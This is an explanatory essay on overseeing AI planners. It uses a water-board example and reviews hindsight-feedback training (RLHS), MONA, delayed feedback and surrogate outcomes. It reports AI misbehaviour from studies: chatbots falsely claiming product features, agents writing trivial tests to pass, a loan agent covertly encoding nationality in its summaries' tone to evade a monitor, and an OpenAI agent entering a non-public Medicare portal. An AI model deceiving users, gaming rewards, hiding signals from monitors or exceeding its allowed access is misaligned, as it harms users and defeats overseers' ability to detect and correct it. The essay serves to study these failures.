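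Stopping at the first good result also exaggerates how well something works. Albers (2019) explains in *The problem with unadjusted multiple and sequential statistical testing* that the measured difference between two groups drifts up and down by chance, so someone who stops once it is large enough tends to stop at a high point. A board that did this in the first district would expect too much from the plan in the rest of the city.

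Group-sequential rules, which come from medical trials, correct for this. Researchers fix the number of looks in advance and demand stronger evidence at some or all of them, so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole trial stays near 5%. The evidence is a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatment does nothing. Ciolino and colleagues give the thresholds for five evenly spaced looks under the best-known rules:

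| Rule | First four looks | Final look |
|---|---|---|
| Pocock | below 0.016 | below 0.016 |
| Peto | below 0.001 | below 0.05 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | very strict at first, then looser | below about 0.04 |

A Brazilian trial of a procedure for removing blood clots after a stroke used a related method that allows more flexible timing. The researchers planned to follow 690 patients but would stop recruiting early if the p-value at the first look was below 0.0125. It was 0.004, based on results from 174 patients, so they stopped. They had enrolled 221 patients by then, and including all of them barely changed the estimated benefit.

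Software companies can save time in the same way. In *Let Them Peek*, Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026) designed a rule for product tests at Meta that estimates, each day from the fifth onwards, how likely the final result is to count as a success. The change is launched if the estimate is high and abandoned if it is low. When they applied the rule to about 2,000 past tests and control runs, it needed 8 days on average instead of the usual 14, though an undecided test could last 17. They also had to account for the same users returning each day, which means a second day's data adds less information than the first. The same would be true of repeated water samples from the same homes.

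These sources disagree about whether a reviewer must obey a stopping rule. Ciolino and colleagues think that stopping rules should generally guide a trial's monitoring board rather than bind it, because the board has other information to consider. Perini and colleagues want software to enforce their rule. They set the threshold for success on the assumption that failing tests stop, so a team that ignores a signal to abandon a test gets extra chances to succeed by luck. Reviewers who want to keep their discretion can set the success threshold as if nobody will obey the signal to abandon, but they will then miss some real improvements.

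The board may not need the same correction when it tests for harm, because abandoning a harmless treatment is much less harmful than continuing a dangerous one. If it tests for a rise in lead five times without correction, it has about a 14% chance of abandoning a harmless treatment and losing some savings. Under Peto's rule, it would need very strong evidence to stop at any of the first four looks, so if lead were rising, children might drink the water for longer. It makes more sense to require stronger evidence for declaring success than for stopping because of harm, as long as the board chooses both thresholds beforehand.

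### When harmless stages add up

A plan can do serious harm even if every stage looks acceptable, because small risks add up. If each stage has a 1% chance of causing serious harm and a board approves 20 of them, it has accepted a total risk of about 18%. Small changes add up too. If the board compares each stage only with the one before, a rule that allows lead levels to rise by one unit per stage will allow a rise of ten units over ten stages. The board can address both problems by comparing every stage with conditions before the plan began and by limiting total risk as well as the risk of each stage.

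Harmful combinations of steps are harder to catch than single harmful steps. Reading a private file and opening a web page are each harmless on their own, but an agent that does both can send the file's contents to a stranger in the web request. Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that, once an agent has read any data, requires approval before a later action that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list.

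In all 29 recorded runs where attackers had successfully manipulated an agent and the harmful action was identifiable, the guard would have asked for approval before that action. A rule that judged each action only by whether it read or wrote data would have done so in 18. Over 1,209 ordinary runs, the guard would have asked 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule. But all 11 extra catches came from treating web requests as possible leaks, and a person asked for approval might still have given it.

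This answers the objection for combinations that somebody has anticipated. For others, the reviewer needs to see the stages together. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) describes one way to do this, by making a task's changes permanent only if the whole sequence meets its conditions. The water board could likewise hold a full review after every few districts that includes somebody who had no part in approving them. The planner should not decide where stages begin and end, because that determines which actions the board judges together.

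## Training AI on feedback given after the results are known

Training can change the planner itself, whereas a checkpoint can only stop individual bad plans. Developers often train language models on human judgement through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs and pick the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each output a score that predicts those choices. In the standard version, if two outputs score r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is e^r₁/(e^r₁ + e^r₂). An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

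People usually compare outputs before anybody has acted on them, so they are giving foresight feedback. Liang and colleagues instead propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), in which evaluators see a simulated result before they choose. They released the work in 2025 and published it in the Findings of ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference.

### Why foresight feedback rewards optimism

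Liang and colleagues start from the user's utility, which adds up the benefits and losses that follow from what the user does after talking to the AI system. Nobody knows this total when the conversation ends, but there are two ways to estimate it:

- The foresight value is the utility the user expects, given what the user believes after the conversation.
- The hindsight value is the utility that a world model expects, where the world model's beliefs do not depend on what the AI system said.

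Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, so a set is worth 1 to them if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. If the customer assigns probability q to a particular set having 8K, its foresight value is the expected value q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. A chatbot that claims the set has 8K might raise q from 0.5 to 0.95, which raises the foresight value from 0 to 0.9 without changing the television.

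Suppose the world model gives the set a 20% chance of having 8K. Buying it then has a hindsight value of −0.6, whatever the chatbot claimed. The chatbot can raise its score only by changing what the customer buys, and it does best by pointing the customer to a set that has 8K.

In one example from the experiments, a chatbot had data on two 8K televisions, priced at $1,860 and $1,438, and a $1,010 television with no resolution specified. After training on immediate feedback, it told a simulated customer that the $1,010 set had 8K, and the customer chose it. After training on hindsight feedback, it recommended the $1,438 set.

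### Three simulated advice services

Liang and colleagues built three settings: an online shop, a restaurant recommendation service and an adviser for online courses. In each conversation, the customer had three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot had access to the features, but the customer had to ask about them. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small models from Meta. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and evaluators and simulated the results. For training, each setting supplied 10,000 comparisons in which an evaluator chose which of two businesses had given better service.

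To measure true utility, the researchers gave a customer 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that lacked the required feature. A suitable purchase scored the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, so buying the $1,860 television when the $1,438 one would do scores 0.77. For Llama-2-7B in the online shop, the results were:

| Training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
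|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, simulated results | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, simulated results | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Customers of the chatbots trained on immediate feedback reported nearly the highest possible satisfaction, but on average they would have been better off buying nothing. Hindsight training left customers only slightly better off than if they had bought nothing. In the restaurant and course settings, RLHF also raised immediate satisfaction while true utility fell.

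Training only on shopping also changed how Llama-3-8B behaved on other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up facts, its average accuracy was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after RLHF and 0.50 after RLHS. This suggests that hindsight training improved its accuracy beyond shopping, although the change is small.

A language model stood in for people throughout this training. To check the model's judgments, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the model on all ten. This is encouraging, but if the true rate of agreement were only 75%, the model would still match the majority on all ten about 6% of the time.

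### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then gave 200 people a shopping task with a chatbot based on Llama-3-8B. Half used a version trained with RLHF, and half used a version trained with RLHS. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asked the chatbot about features or prices, and decided whether to buy. They then rated the service from 1 to 5. Next, buyers learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

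| | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after seeing the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the RLHS chatbot, because the difference appeared only once people knew what they had bought. Immediate ratings of the RLHS chatbot were also positively correlated with true utility, while those of the RLHF chatbot had no significant relationship with it. The early rating was therefore close to useless as a surrogate outcome for the system that needed checking.

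The study used only ten shopping scenarios, with chatbot answers generated beforehand, so one misleading answer could affect many participants. The reported significance tests treat participants as independent, so they probably overstate how certain the result is. The task was also unusually favourable to hindsight, because one fact about the item determined whether the purchase was good, and the buyer learned that fact within minutes.

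### How much of the future an evaluator has to see

For decisions with longer effects, Liang and colleagues work out how much an evaluator can miss by seeing only the first N steps after the AI system has finished. Let g be the discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A reward t steps away counts g^t times as much as the same reward now. If the best and worst possible rewards in one step differ by R, the steps beyond the window can change the comparison between two AI systems by at most

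R·(g^(N+1) + g^(N+2) + …) = g^(N+1)·R/(1 − g)

The largest possible total over the whole future is R/(1 − g), and the part the evaluator doesn't see is at most g^(N+1) of it. With g = 0.99, this limit falls to 1% after about 458 steps, or 15 months if each step is a day. It takes 43 steps with g = 0.9 and 4,602 with g = 0.999. If the window is long enough, an evaluator who chooses somewhat randomly will still prefer each option about as often as one who could see the whole future.

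This is less reassuring for the water board. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, harm a year from now counts only 2.6% as much as the same harm today. Most people would not agree that a child's exposure to lead matters 39 times less because it happens next year. Without discounting (g = 1), the bound is infinite, so no finite window is long enough unless someone knows by other means that the effects have ended.

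The bound also assumes that whatever the evaluator sees within the window is correct. It covers results that come too late to be seen, but not mistakes in a simulation.

### Whether a simulated result is only another forecast

RLHS resembles forecast-based review in that a simulator predicts what will happen. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's errors do much less damage if they are independent of what the chatbot says. This requires that the conversation affect the result only by changing what the customer does, which developers can ensure by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The simulator might still be wrong about a television, but the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

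To see how much the simulator's accuracy matters, the researchers replaced the large simulator with Llama-2-7B, the same model they were training. With PPO, true utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the large simulator and −0.71 for immediate feedback, so the weak simulator kept 93% of the improvement. In this setting, keeping the chatbot's claims out of the forecast mattered far more than making the forecast more accurate.

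A weak model can tell whether a television has 8K, but simulating a water treatment requires predicting chemistry over months. Suppose the simulator always underestimates how much one type of chemical corrodes lead pipes. Training would then reward the planner for proposing that chemical, even if the planner never exaggerated anything. Keeping the simulator independent of the planner stops the planner from causing errors in it, but training can still reward plans that benefit from existing errors, particularly when those errors always point in the same direction.

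It is also harder to keep the simulator independent of a plan than of a sales conversation. The features of a television stay the same whatever the chatbot says, so the simulator doesn't need to see the chat. But it can't simulate a water treatment without knowing which chemical the planner proposes. Developers would have to give the simulator the chemical and the dose but withhold the planner's claims about them. This is feasible when the plan is a few settings, but much less so when it is a long document that mixes instructions with arguments for them.

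Real results would avoid the simulator's errors, but collecting them means letting people act on bad advice, and some results would come too late to use in training. Liang and colleagues concede that one simple simulated result may not be enough for processes with many stages.

### Approving each step in advance

Farquhar and colleagues object to rewarding later results because doing so can teach multi-step reward hacking, which they define as a strategy where at least two steps are needed and none of them is enough alone. In their block-pushing task, for example, blocking the camera earns the agent nothing until it pushes in a second block.

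Process supervision, in which a reviewer judges each step, does not prevent this on its own. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives earlier steps credit for later rewards, so it can train an AI to follow a process that looks good to the reviewer and also manipulates the final score. In a post about their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), Farquhar, Lindner and Shah treat what the reviewer judges and how far back credit is given as two largely separate choices. MONA mainly changes the second.

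Let r₁ be the reward for the current step, r₂ the reward for the next one, and so on. Training pushes the agent to choose the action that maximises one of these:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning: r₁ + g·r₂ + g²·r₃ + …
- MONA: r₁ + a₁

Here a₁ is the approval, a reviewer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to take actions whose benefits come much later, but only if the reviewer expects those benefits. In practice, developers split each recorded run into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and train on each step as though it were a whole task.

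In one of the experiments, an agent writes ten tests for a program and then writes the program. A language model scores the tests for correctness but not thoroughness, and this score has a tenth of the weight of the program's reward, which is the share of the agent's own tests that the program passes. Suppose thorough and trivial tests would both earn 0.1, and the program would pass 70% of the thorough tests but all of the trivial ones. Without discounting, ordinary training favours trivial tests, because their total reward is 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, compared with 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 for thorough tests. MONA counts only the 0.1 when training the test-writing step, so it favours neither. This removes the reason to write trivial tests, but any reason to write thorough ones would have to come from the approval.

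### What happened in the MONA experiments

Farquhar and colleagues ran this test-writing task with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on 649 training problems. After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, it wrote a test with a list already in order and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. The MONA agent scored lower on the agents' own tests but higher on tests that neither agent had seen. The researchers had told the model to program badly so that training had something to improve, and they believe this affected learning in subtle ways.

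In the second task, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. In the artificial data, the applicant's nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. The agent was not supposed to use nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

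MONA scored close to 0.4. Ordinary training scored higher, which was possible only by using nationality, yet the monitor penalised almost nothing in either case. The agent with ordinary training had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. One applicant earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. When her nationality was listed as Welsh, the agent mentioned a very low debt ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the agent warned about an extremely low margin. Changing the nationality labels across the data sharply lowered the ordinary agent's score but had little effect on MONA's.

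*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* reports, from the original experiment's published data, that in the block-pushing task the agent with ordinary training blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases. The MONA agent never did this, and it completed the task as intended in 99.9% of cases. But it was trained with perfect approval, which the researchers had calculated from an agent that already behaved correctly, and no reviewer of a strong planner could supply such approval.

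The follow-up tested a more realistic source of approval, a model that had learned from example runs to estimate how likely an action was to belong to good or bad behaviour. The agent again did no reward hacking, but in the best run it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of cases. These were small pilot runs. The best one had about 1,500 training steps, compared with roughly a million in the original work. The agent may have avoided cheating only because it had learned to do very little, so the result doesn't show whether learned approval works.

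Farquhar and colleagues had more success when they added random errors to perfect approval. Even with large errors, the AI performed well without hacking at some setting of how far ahead training looked. But random errors are easier to deal with than the systematic errors a misled reviewer would make.

### What happens when approval depends on results

MONA failed in the loan task when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on simulated results, which would spare reviewers from having to guess. They gave each summary to a copy of the model that training did not change, let the copy accept or reject the application, and used the result as the approval for the summary. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to use nationality too.

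The loan task's set-up is close to that of RLHS, where a simulated customer reads what the chatbot wrote and makes a decision. The studies had different outcomes because they rewarded different things. In the shop, people did want the required feature, so the simulated result corrected a false impression. In the loan task, the researchers deliberately rewarded a result that differed from what people wanted, so including that result restored the incentive to cheat. Neither experiment provides much evidence about cases where the reviewer's forecast and the measured result are both somewhat wrong, which are probably the most common.

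Farquhar and colleagues list several ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe. In the safest, reviewers approve a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves. Less strict reviewers approve steps that seem useful given how the agent would continue. Reviewers can also consult a better forecaster, such as a prediction market, but traders who noticed the hidden nationality signal might bet on a high score without saying why. Approval based on simulated results comes next. Approval based on real results comes last because rewarding those results recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers have not measured how quickly safety falls from one method to the next.

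They also disagree with RLHS about how long a period feedback should cover. According to the bound above, a longer window brings the evaluator closer to the user's true utility. In the block-pushing experiments, looking further ahead at first helped the agent complete the task, but looking further still taught it to block the camera. Developers who lengthen the window therefore catch more delayed harm but also make it easier for the agent to learn strategies that fool the measurements. The best length depends on how hard the measurements are to fool, which developers usually don't know, so no formula gives it.

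### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than one trained the ordinary way, because MONA does not maximise total reward. If the reward measures the goal well, as it did for AlphaGo, earning less of it means performing worse.

The loss is limited, since Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval measures how well a human expert would do from the next state onwards, a perfectly trained MONA agent will do at least as well as that expert. The agent can also work faster and on a larger scale than people, or propose a new strategy and explain to the reviewer why it would work. But the reviewer's understanding still limits what the agent can learn, and that same limit made forecast-based review unreliable. In early 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA for the systems of the time because developers could probably still detect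 and correct reward hacking.

MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the test-writing task, some agents wrote programs that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. Developers can make the steps smaller, ideally small enough for a reviewer to assess accurately. If changing the treatment for the whole city is one step, the planner needs only one misleading report to get it approved. Making each district a separate step limits the damage that can follow from a single approval.

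Removing an incentive doesn't guarantee good behaviour. An agent may have picked up unwanted goals elsewhere in its training, or the steps that look best to a reviewer may happen to lead to a bad outcome. More foresight doesn't always give a higher return, even by the agent's own measure. In a small decision problem constructed by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

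### Which manipulation each method removes

| How a system could gain an undeserved reward | Hindsight feedback | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Raising false hopes about one piece of advice | Removes the incentive if the result is independent of the advice | Leaves it |
| Using an early step to distort a later reward | Leaves it | Removes the incentive unless approval depends on results |
| Exploiting a constant error in a simulator | Leaves it if the results are simulated | Avoids it if reviewers use no simulator |
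| Exploiting a constant error in a reviewer's forecasts | Removes it where results correct the error | Leaves it |

RLHS addresses the false hopes in the first row. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent still has an incentive to make a reviewer think its action will turn out well. They would deal with this through scalable oversight, arguing that single steps are easier to judge than long strategies. The shopping results cast some doubt on this. Each misleading answer was a short claim about one product, and customers believed it because they had no way to check. Better reviewers might have caught it, but only if they could see the list of features.

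MONA still allows results to be used in deciding what happens next. In the discussion below their post, Farquhar and colleagues consider an agent that is booking a restaurant table and clicks on the menu by mistake, with the reviewer's approval. The reviewer can see where the agent has ended up and approve going back. Farquhar and colleagues would even let the reviewer see the immediate effect of a click before scoring it, but they rule out rewarding an earlier step because of how the whole task turned out.

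The water board could likewise use the lead levels from the first district to decide about the second, while the planner's training reward for the first proposal stayed based on the board's judgment beforehand. This would combine staged execution with MONA. The planner would not learn directly from the lead levels, but they would still influence its training indirectly, because the board would learn from them and its later approvals would reflect that. If the board comes to trust a type of proposal because it produces good readings, and those readings are misleading, the planner will eventually be rewarded for misleading readings. This should happen more slowly than under ordinary training, and people would have a chance to notice, but MONA's argument does not rule it out.

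### Seeing consequences without seeing actions

Economists have studied a third arrangement, in which the supervisor sees the result but not what the expert did. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) showed that this can work better than when the supervisor sees both. In the paper's model, an expert chooses between two actions, only one of which is right. The expert wants to seem able, and the supervisor judges the expert's ability from whatever the supervisor can see.

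In Prat's example, both actions are equally likely to be right, and half of experts are good. A good expert always recognises a situation that calls for action 1, but can only guess in one that calls for action 2. A bad expert always guesses. A good expert would therefore choose action 1 more often than action 2. If all experts followed their own judgement, 60% of those who chose action 1 would be good, compared with a third of those who chose action 2.

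If the employer sees the action, an expert who privately favours action 2 will look better by choosing action 1. The choice then doesn't depend on the expert's judgement. It is right half the time, and the employer learns nothing about which experts are good. If the employer sees only whether the choice worked, an expert looks most able by being right, so the expert follows the private judgement and is right 5/8 of the time. The employer also learns something about ability, because 60% of successful experts are good, compared with a third of unsuccessful ones.

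This suggests another drawback of approving steps in advance. A reviewer who rewards the steps they expect from a competent planner may train a planner to ignore what it alone has worked out. The analogy is loose, because Prat's expert wants a good reputation, while a training algorithm changes a model directly. But a developer who keeps the model whose proposals look most competent creates a similar pressure.

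Hiding the actions works in Prat's model because the employer sees the true result, which cannot be faked. In the loan task, a reviewer who looked only at the score would have preferred the agent that secretly used nationality. The researchers found the problem only by testing how the agent reached its decisions, changing the nationality and nothing else. A developer could keep the results of such tests out of the training reward and still use them to decide whether to release the model.

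Seeing true results can do harm too. Fox and Van Weelden point out in *Costly transparency* that an expert whose employer will see the consequences may choose whatever is most likely to be right, even if one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. Suppose, as before, that the cheaper water treatment gains the city 1 unit if the pipes hold and loses it 50 if they corrode, and that they have a 5% chance of corroding. A planner rewarded for each good result will recommend the treatment because it works 95% of the time, although the city can expect to lose 0.05 × 50 − 0.95 × 1 = 1.55 units. The board could make the reward depend on the size of the gain or loss, but about 60% of the time, ten trials would show no corrosion.

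## Results that arrive late

Checkpoints and training rewards can only use results that have already arrived, which is why premise 2 matters. The water board faces three delays before a bad result changes anything:

- The effect has to occur. Pipes take months to corrode.
- Somebody has to detect it. If the board samples taps once a quarter, lead could be in the water for three months before a sample shows it.
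- Somebody has to act. The laboratory reports to the board, the board waits for its next meeting, and operators then change the chemical.

Each delay needs a different remedy. More frequent sampling shortens the time it takes to detect corrosion, but not the time the pipes take to corrode. Letting operators switch back to the old chemical without a vote might save weeks, but only after somebody has seen the readings.

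### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

Even when an effect is immediate, people can take months to detect it and act on it. In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), for one task the model was supposed to use published statistics to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. Instead, it found a way into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files.

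Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages released in parliament:

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
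| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the vulnerability exists | 88 |

It was still 18 June in the United States when the breach happened, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister used that date.

OpenAI had records of what the agent did but took up to 54 days to notice the breach. It found the breach only because it was reviewing old training and evaluation runs after a separate incident in July involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then took at least 29 days to tell the agency, and used an email address meant for tip-offs from the public. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said it should have handled its response better.

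Even then, it was still unclear what had happened. The September email said that OpenAI had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, but IT-Online's account of the later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have found more in the meantime, or the two statements may have used "credentials" in different senses. Either way, a reviewer who acts on the first report of a result may have to revise the decision.

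### Decisions made before the first verdict

Suppose an AI planner makes 200 decisions a day, and each takes 180 days to show its result. The planner will have made 36,000 decisions before the reviewer learns how the first one turned out. If 1% of them share a fault, 360 bad decisions will already be in progress. Even if the reviewer corrects the planner that same day, the results of those decisions will keep arriving for another six months. If the reviewer has to see the results of each correction before making the next, the planner can be corrected only twice a year.

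Delay also raises costs in the earlier stock-ordering example, where faults began at a rate of 0.01 per day, each wasted $10,000 per day, and the total cost was about $632 per day at best. If a fault has no visible effect for 30 days, the average cost rises by

0.01 × $10,000 × 30 = $3,000 per day

This sum doesn't depend on the time between reviews, so the best interval is still 6.3 days, and extra checkpoints can't reduce the $3,000. A smaller stage does reduce the cost, to $150 per day if the system runs only a twentieth of the shops.

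### How much delay costs a learner

Computer scientists have worked out how much delayed feedback reduces the reward of a learner that has to keep choosing between the same options. They measure the learner's loss as regret, which is the total reward from always choosing the best single option minus the total the learner gets. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows that delay adds a fixed amount to regret if each option's average reward stays the same over time, but multiplies regret if the rewards can change in any way.

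Suppose first that nothing changes. The learner tries two water treatments on alternate days, one of which is worse by 0.1 units per day, and results take 180 days. By the time the first result arrives, the learner has used the worse treatment 90 times and lost 9 units. After that, a new result arrives every day, so the learner loses these 9 units only once, whether it continues for one year or fifty. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) gives a general formula for this extra loss, which also comes to 9 units here, ignoring constant factors. It also lists a matching lower bound, so no learner can avoid a loss of about this size in general.

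If the rewards can change, the learner may never catch up. Weinberger and Ordentlich solved a version of this problem in 2002, where the delay is always d rounds and the learner eventually sees what every option would have earned. Their solution runs d + 1 separate copies of a learner, which take turns so that each has its last result before it chooses again. Over T rounds, each copy gets T/(d + 1) turns. If regret without delay grows like √T, the total is

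(d + 1) × √(T/(d + 1)) = √(T(d + 1))

A delay of 180 rounds therefore multiplies regret by √181, or about 13.5. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) confirms that this is the best possible rate. The worst case is a world that changes every 181 days, because the learner finishes learning about one period just as the next begins. In ten years of daily decisions, the learner would get only about 20 separate lessons.

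Delay also changes which learning method is best. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) compares a learner that always picks the option that currently looks most promising with one that tries all the remaining options equally and drops those that are clearly worse. With K options and a delay of d rounds, the second learner needs about Km + d rounds to collect m results for each option. The first can need K(m + d), because it may wait for poor results from one option before moving to the next. For ten treatments tried one per day, with 20 results each and a delay of 180 days, the second learner needs about 380 days and the first can need 2,000, so it makes sense to run trials side by side when results are late.

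These calculations assume that good and bad results take equally long to arrive. For the water board, the savings appear within a day but the lead takes months, so the early evidence is too favourable. Lancewicki and colleagues give the example of medical trials, where some side effects take longer than others to appear. If a treatment fails 20% of the time, and successes show after a week but failures only after a year, anyone who checks within the first year will see no failures.

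This bias makes learning much slower. When delay is unrelated to the result, the regret it adds in their method depends on the median delay, so half the results can be extremely late without adding much. When delay depends on the result, the learner has to wait for nearly all of them. If the best option beats the next by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the relevant delay is the time by which 97.5% of results have arrived.

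All of this theory assumes that a single bad decision can do only limited damage and that the learner can continue afterwards, so it doesn't cover permanent harm.

### Benefits lost while waiting

A reviewer who waits for results also gives up whatever the plan would have achieved in the meantime. The following example is again the author's own. Suppose that from the start, the stock-ordering system either works and saves $5,000 per day across all the shops, or is faulty and wastes $10,000 per day. Nobody can tell which for 30 days. The company can start by using the system in every shop or in a twentieth of them.

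The small trial avoids 95% of the waste if the system is faulty but gives up 95% of the savings if it works. With a probability p of a fault, the trial is worthwhile only if

p × $10,000 > (1 − p) × $5,000

or p is above one in three. The length of the delay cancels out, since waiting longer raises the cost of both mistakes equally. A company that thinks a fault is unlikely would do better to launch everywhere, provided that the harm stops when it switches the system off. If some harm continues after that, a trial makes sense at a lower probability.

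If a company holds back a planner for 180 days to wait for results while a rival releases a similar one immediately, its customers may leave before the results arrive. Both companies might prefer that neither launch early, but each would have reason to launch early if it expected the other to. The developer may also have replaced a version by the time its results arrive.

Online platforms show how organisations behave when the results they care about are slow to arrive. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. All the participants agreed that platforms care most about long-term business results, and that experiments long enough to observe them would be infeasible. Typical experiments last between three days and three months, and companies extrapolate the long-term results from those.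 Competition may be only part of the reason experiments are so short, since large platforms run at least 10,000 a year and could hardly give each one a year to finish.

### When an early measurement stands in for a late one

Reviewers who can't wait usually rely on a surrogate outcome. Suppose the water board hangs strips of lead in the treated water and weighs them after a month to see how much metal has dissolved. This is much faster than waiting for results from the pipes, but the board needs to know when the strips are a safe substitute.

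The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a test for this in 1989. An early measurement satisfies the Prentice criterion if, once somebody knows the measurement, knowing whether the treatment took place says nothing more about the later result. In symbols:

P(later result | surrogate, treatment) = P(later result | surrogate)

For the water board, this means that if the strips lose the same weight under the old and new chemicals, the risk of lead at the tap must also be the same. That would be false if the new chemical loosened old deposits inside the pipes, because new strips have no deposits to loosen. The treatment's whole effect on the later result has to show up in the surrogate, even if the surrogate predicts that result in general.

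The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed that a plausible surrogate can fail badly. Doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so many prescribed drugs that suppressed them. The trial tested whether this saved lives. Researchers first looked for a drug that suppressed a patient's irregular beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported in 1991 that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients assigned to the drugs encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 assigned to a placebo.

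The drugs reduced irregular heartbeats, the surrogate measure, but more than doubled the death rate, from 3.5% to 8.3%. A reviewer who checked only heartbeats would have approved them. Irregular beats were a real warning sign, but the drugs also affected the heart in ways that the beat count did not capture.

### Cancer drugs approved on early evidence

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had a formal process, called accelerated approval, for approving drugs based on surrogates. As *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* explains, it lets patients with serious conditions and unmet needs get a drug if a surrogate is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The manufacturer must then run a confirmatory trial. For cancer drugs, common surrogates are the share of patients whose tumours shrink by at least 30% and the time until the cancer grows or the patient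 dies.

The later results have been mixed. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that 34 of 102 confirmatory trials showed a significant improvement in overall survival. Only 35 reported on quality of life, and 14 of those showed an improvement. Of the trials that could be graded on a broader scale of clinical benefit, 47% received a high rating and 23% a low one. *Assessment of Coverage in England of Cancer Drugs* found that confirmatory trials had shown longer survival for 19 of 87 approved uses of cancer drugs that were still on the market.

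The surrogate may still have been right in some of the other cases, because a trial can miss a real benefit if it has too few patients. A drug that delays symptoms may also be worth having even if nobody lives longer, and some patients got an effective drug years earlier than they otherwise would have. But for many of these drugs, the FDA accepted a forecast of longer life that later evidence did not confirm.

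The later evidence did not always arrive, either. Nearly half of the uses that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2020 lacked completed confirmatory trials. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* examined 38 drugs approved between 2012 and 2017, for which the FDA had allowed a median of 49 months to complete the trials. For 23 of them, every confirmatory trial used another surrogate as its main measure. Once a company is selling a drug, it may have little commercial reason to hurry a trial that could end those sales.

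Good results also arrived sooner than disappointing ones. The median time from accelerated to full approval was 2.15 years for drugs whose confirmatory trial showed a survival benefit and 3.70 years for drugs whose trial didn't. Anyone who judged the programme by the drugs that had gained full approval within three years would therefore have been too optimistic, the bias that Lancewicki and colleagues describe.

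The problem extends beyond accelerated approval. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* cites an earlier study of cancer drug approvals from 2008 to 2012, 67% of which relied on surrogates. After a median of about four and a half years on the market, 86% of the drugs approved on surrogates either had failed to show longer survival or still had unknown effects on survival.

### Combining early measurements into an index

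A single surrogate rarely captures everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into one prediction of the later result. They use two sets of data. The experiment records who received the treatment and their early results, but not the late ones. An older set of records has early and late results for other people, but doesn't say who received the treatment. The method has three steps:

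1. Use the older records to learn how early results and background characteristics predict the late result.
2. Apply that prediction to everyone in the experiment. Each person's predicted late result is their surrogate index.
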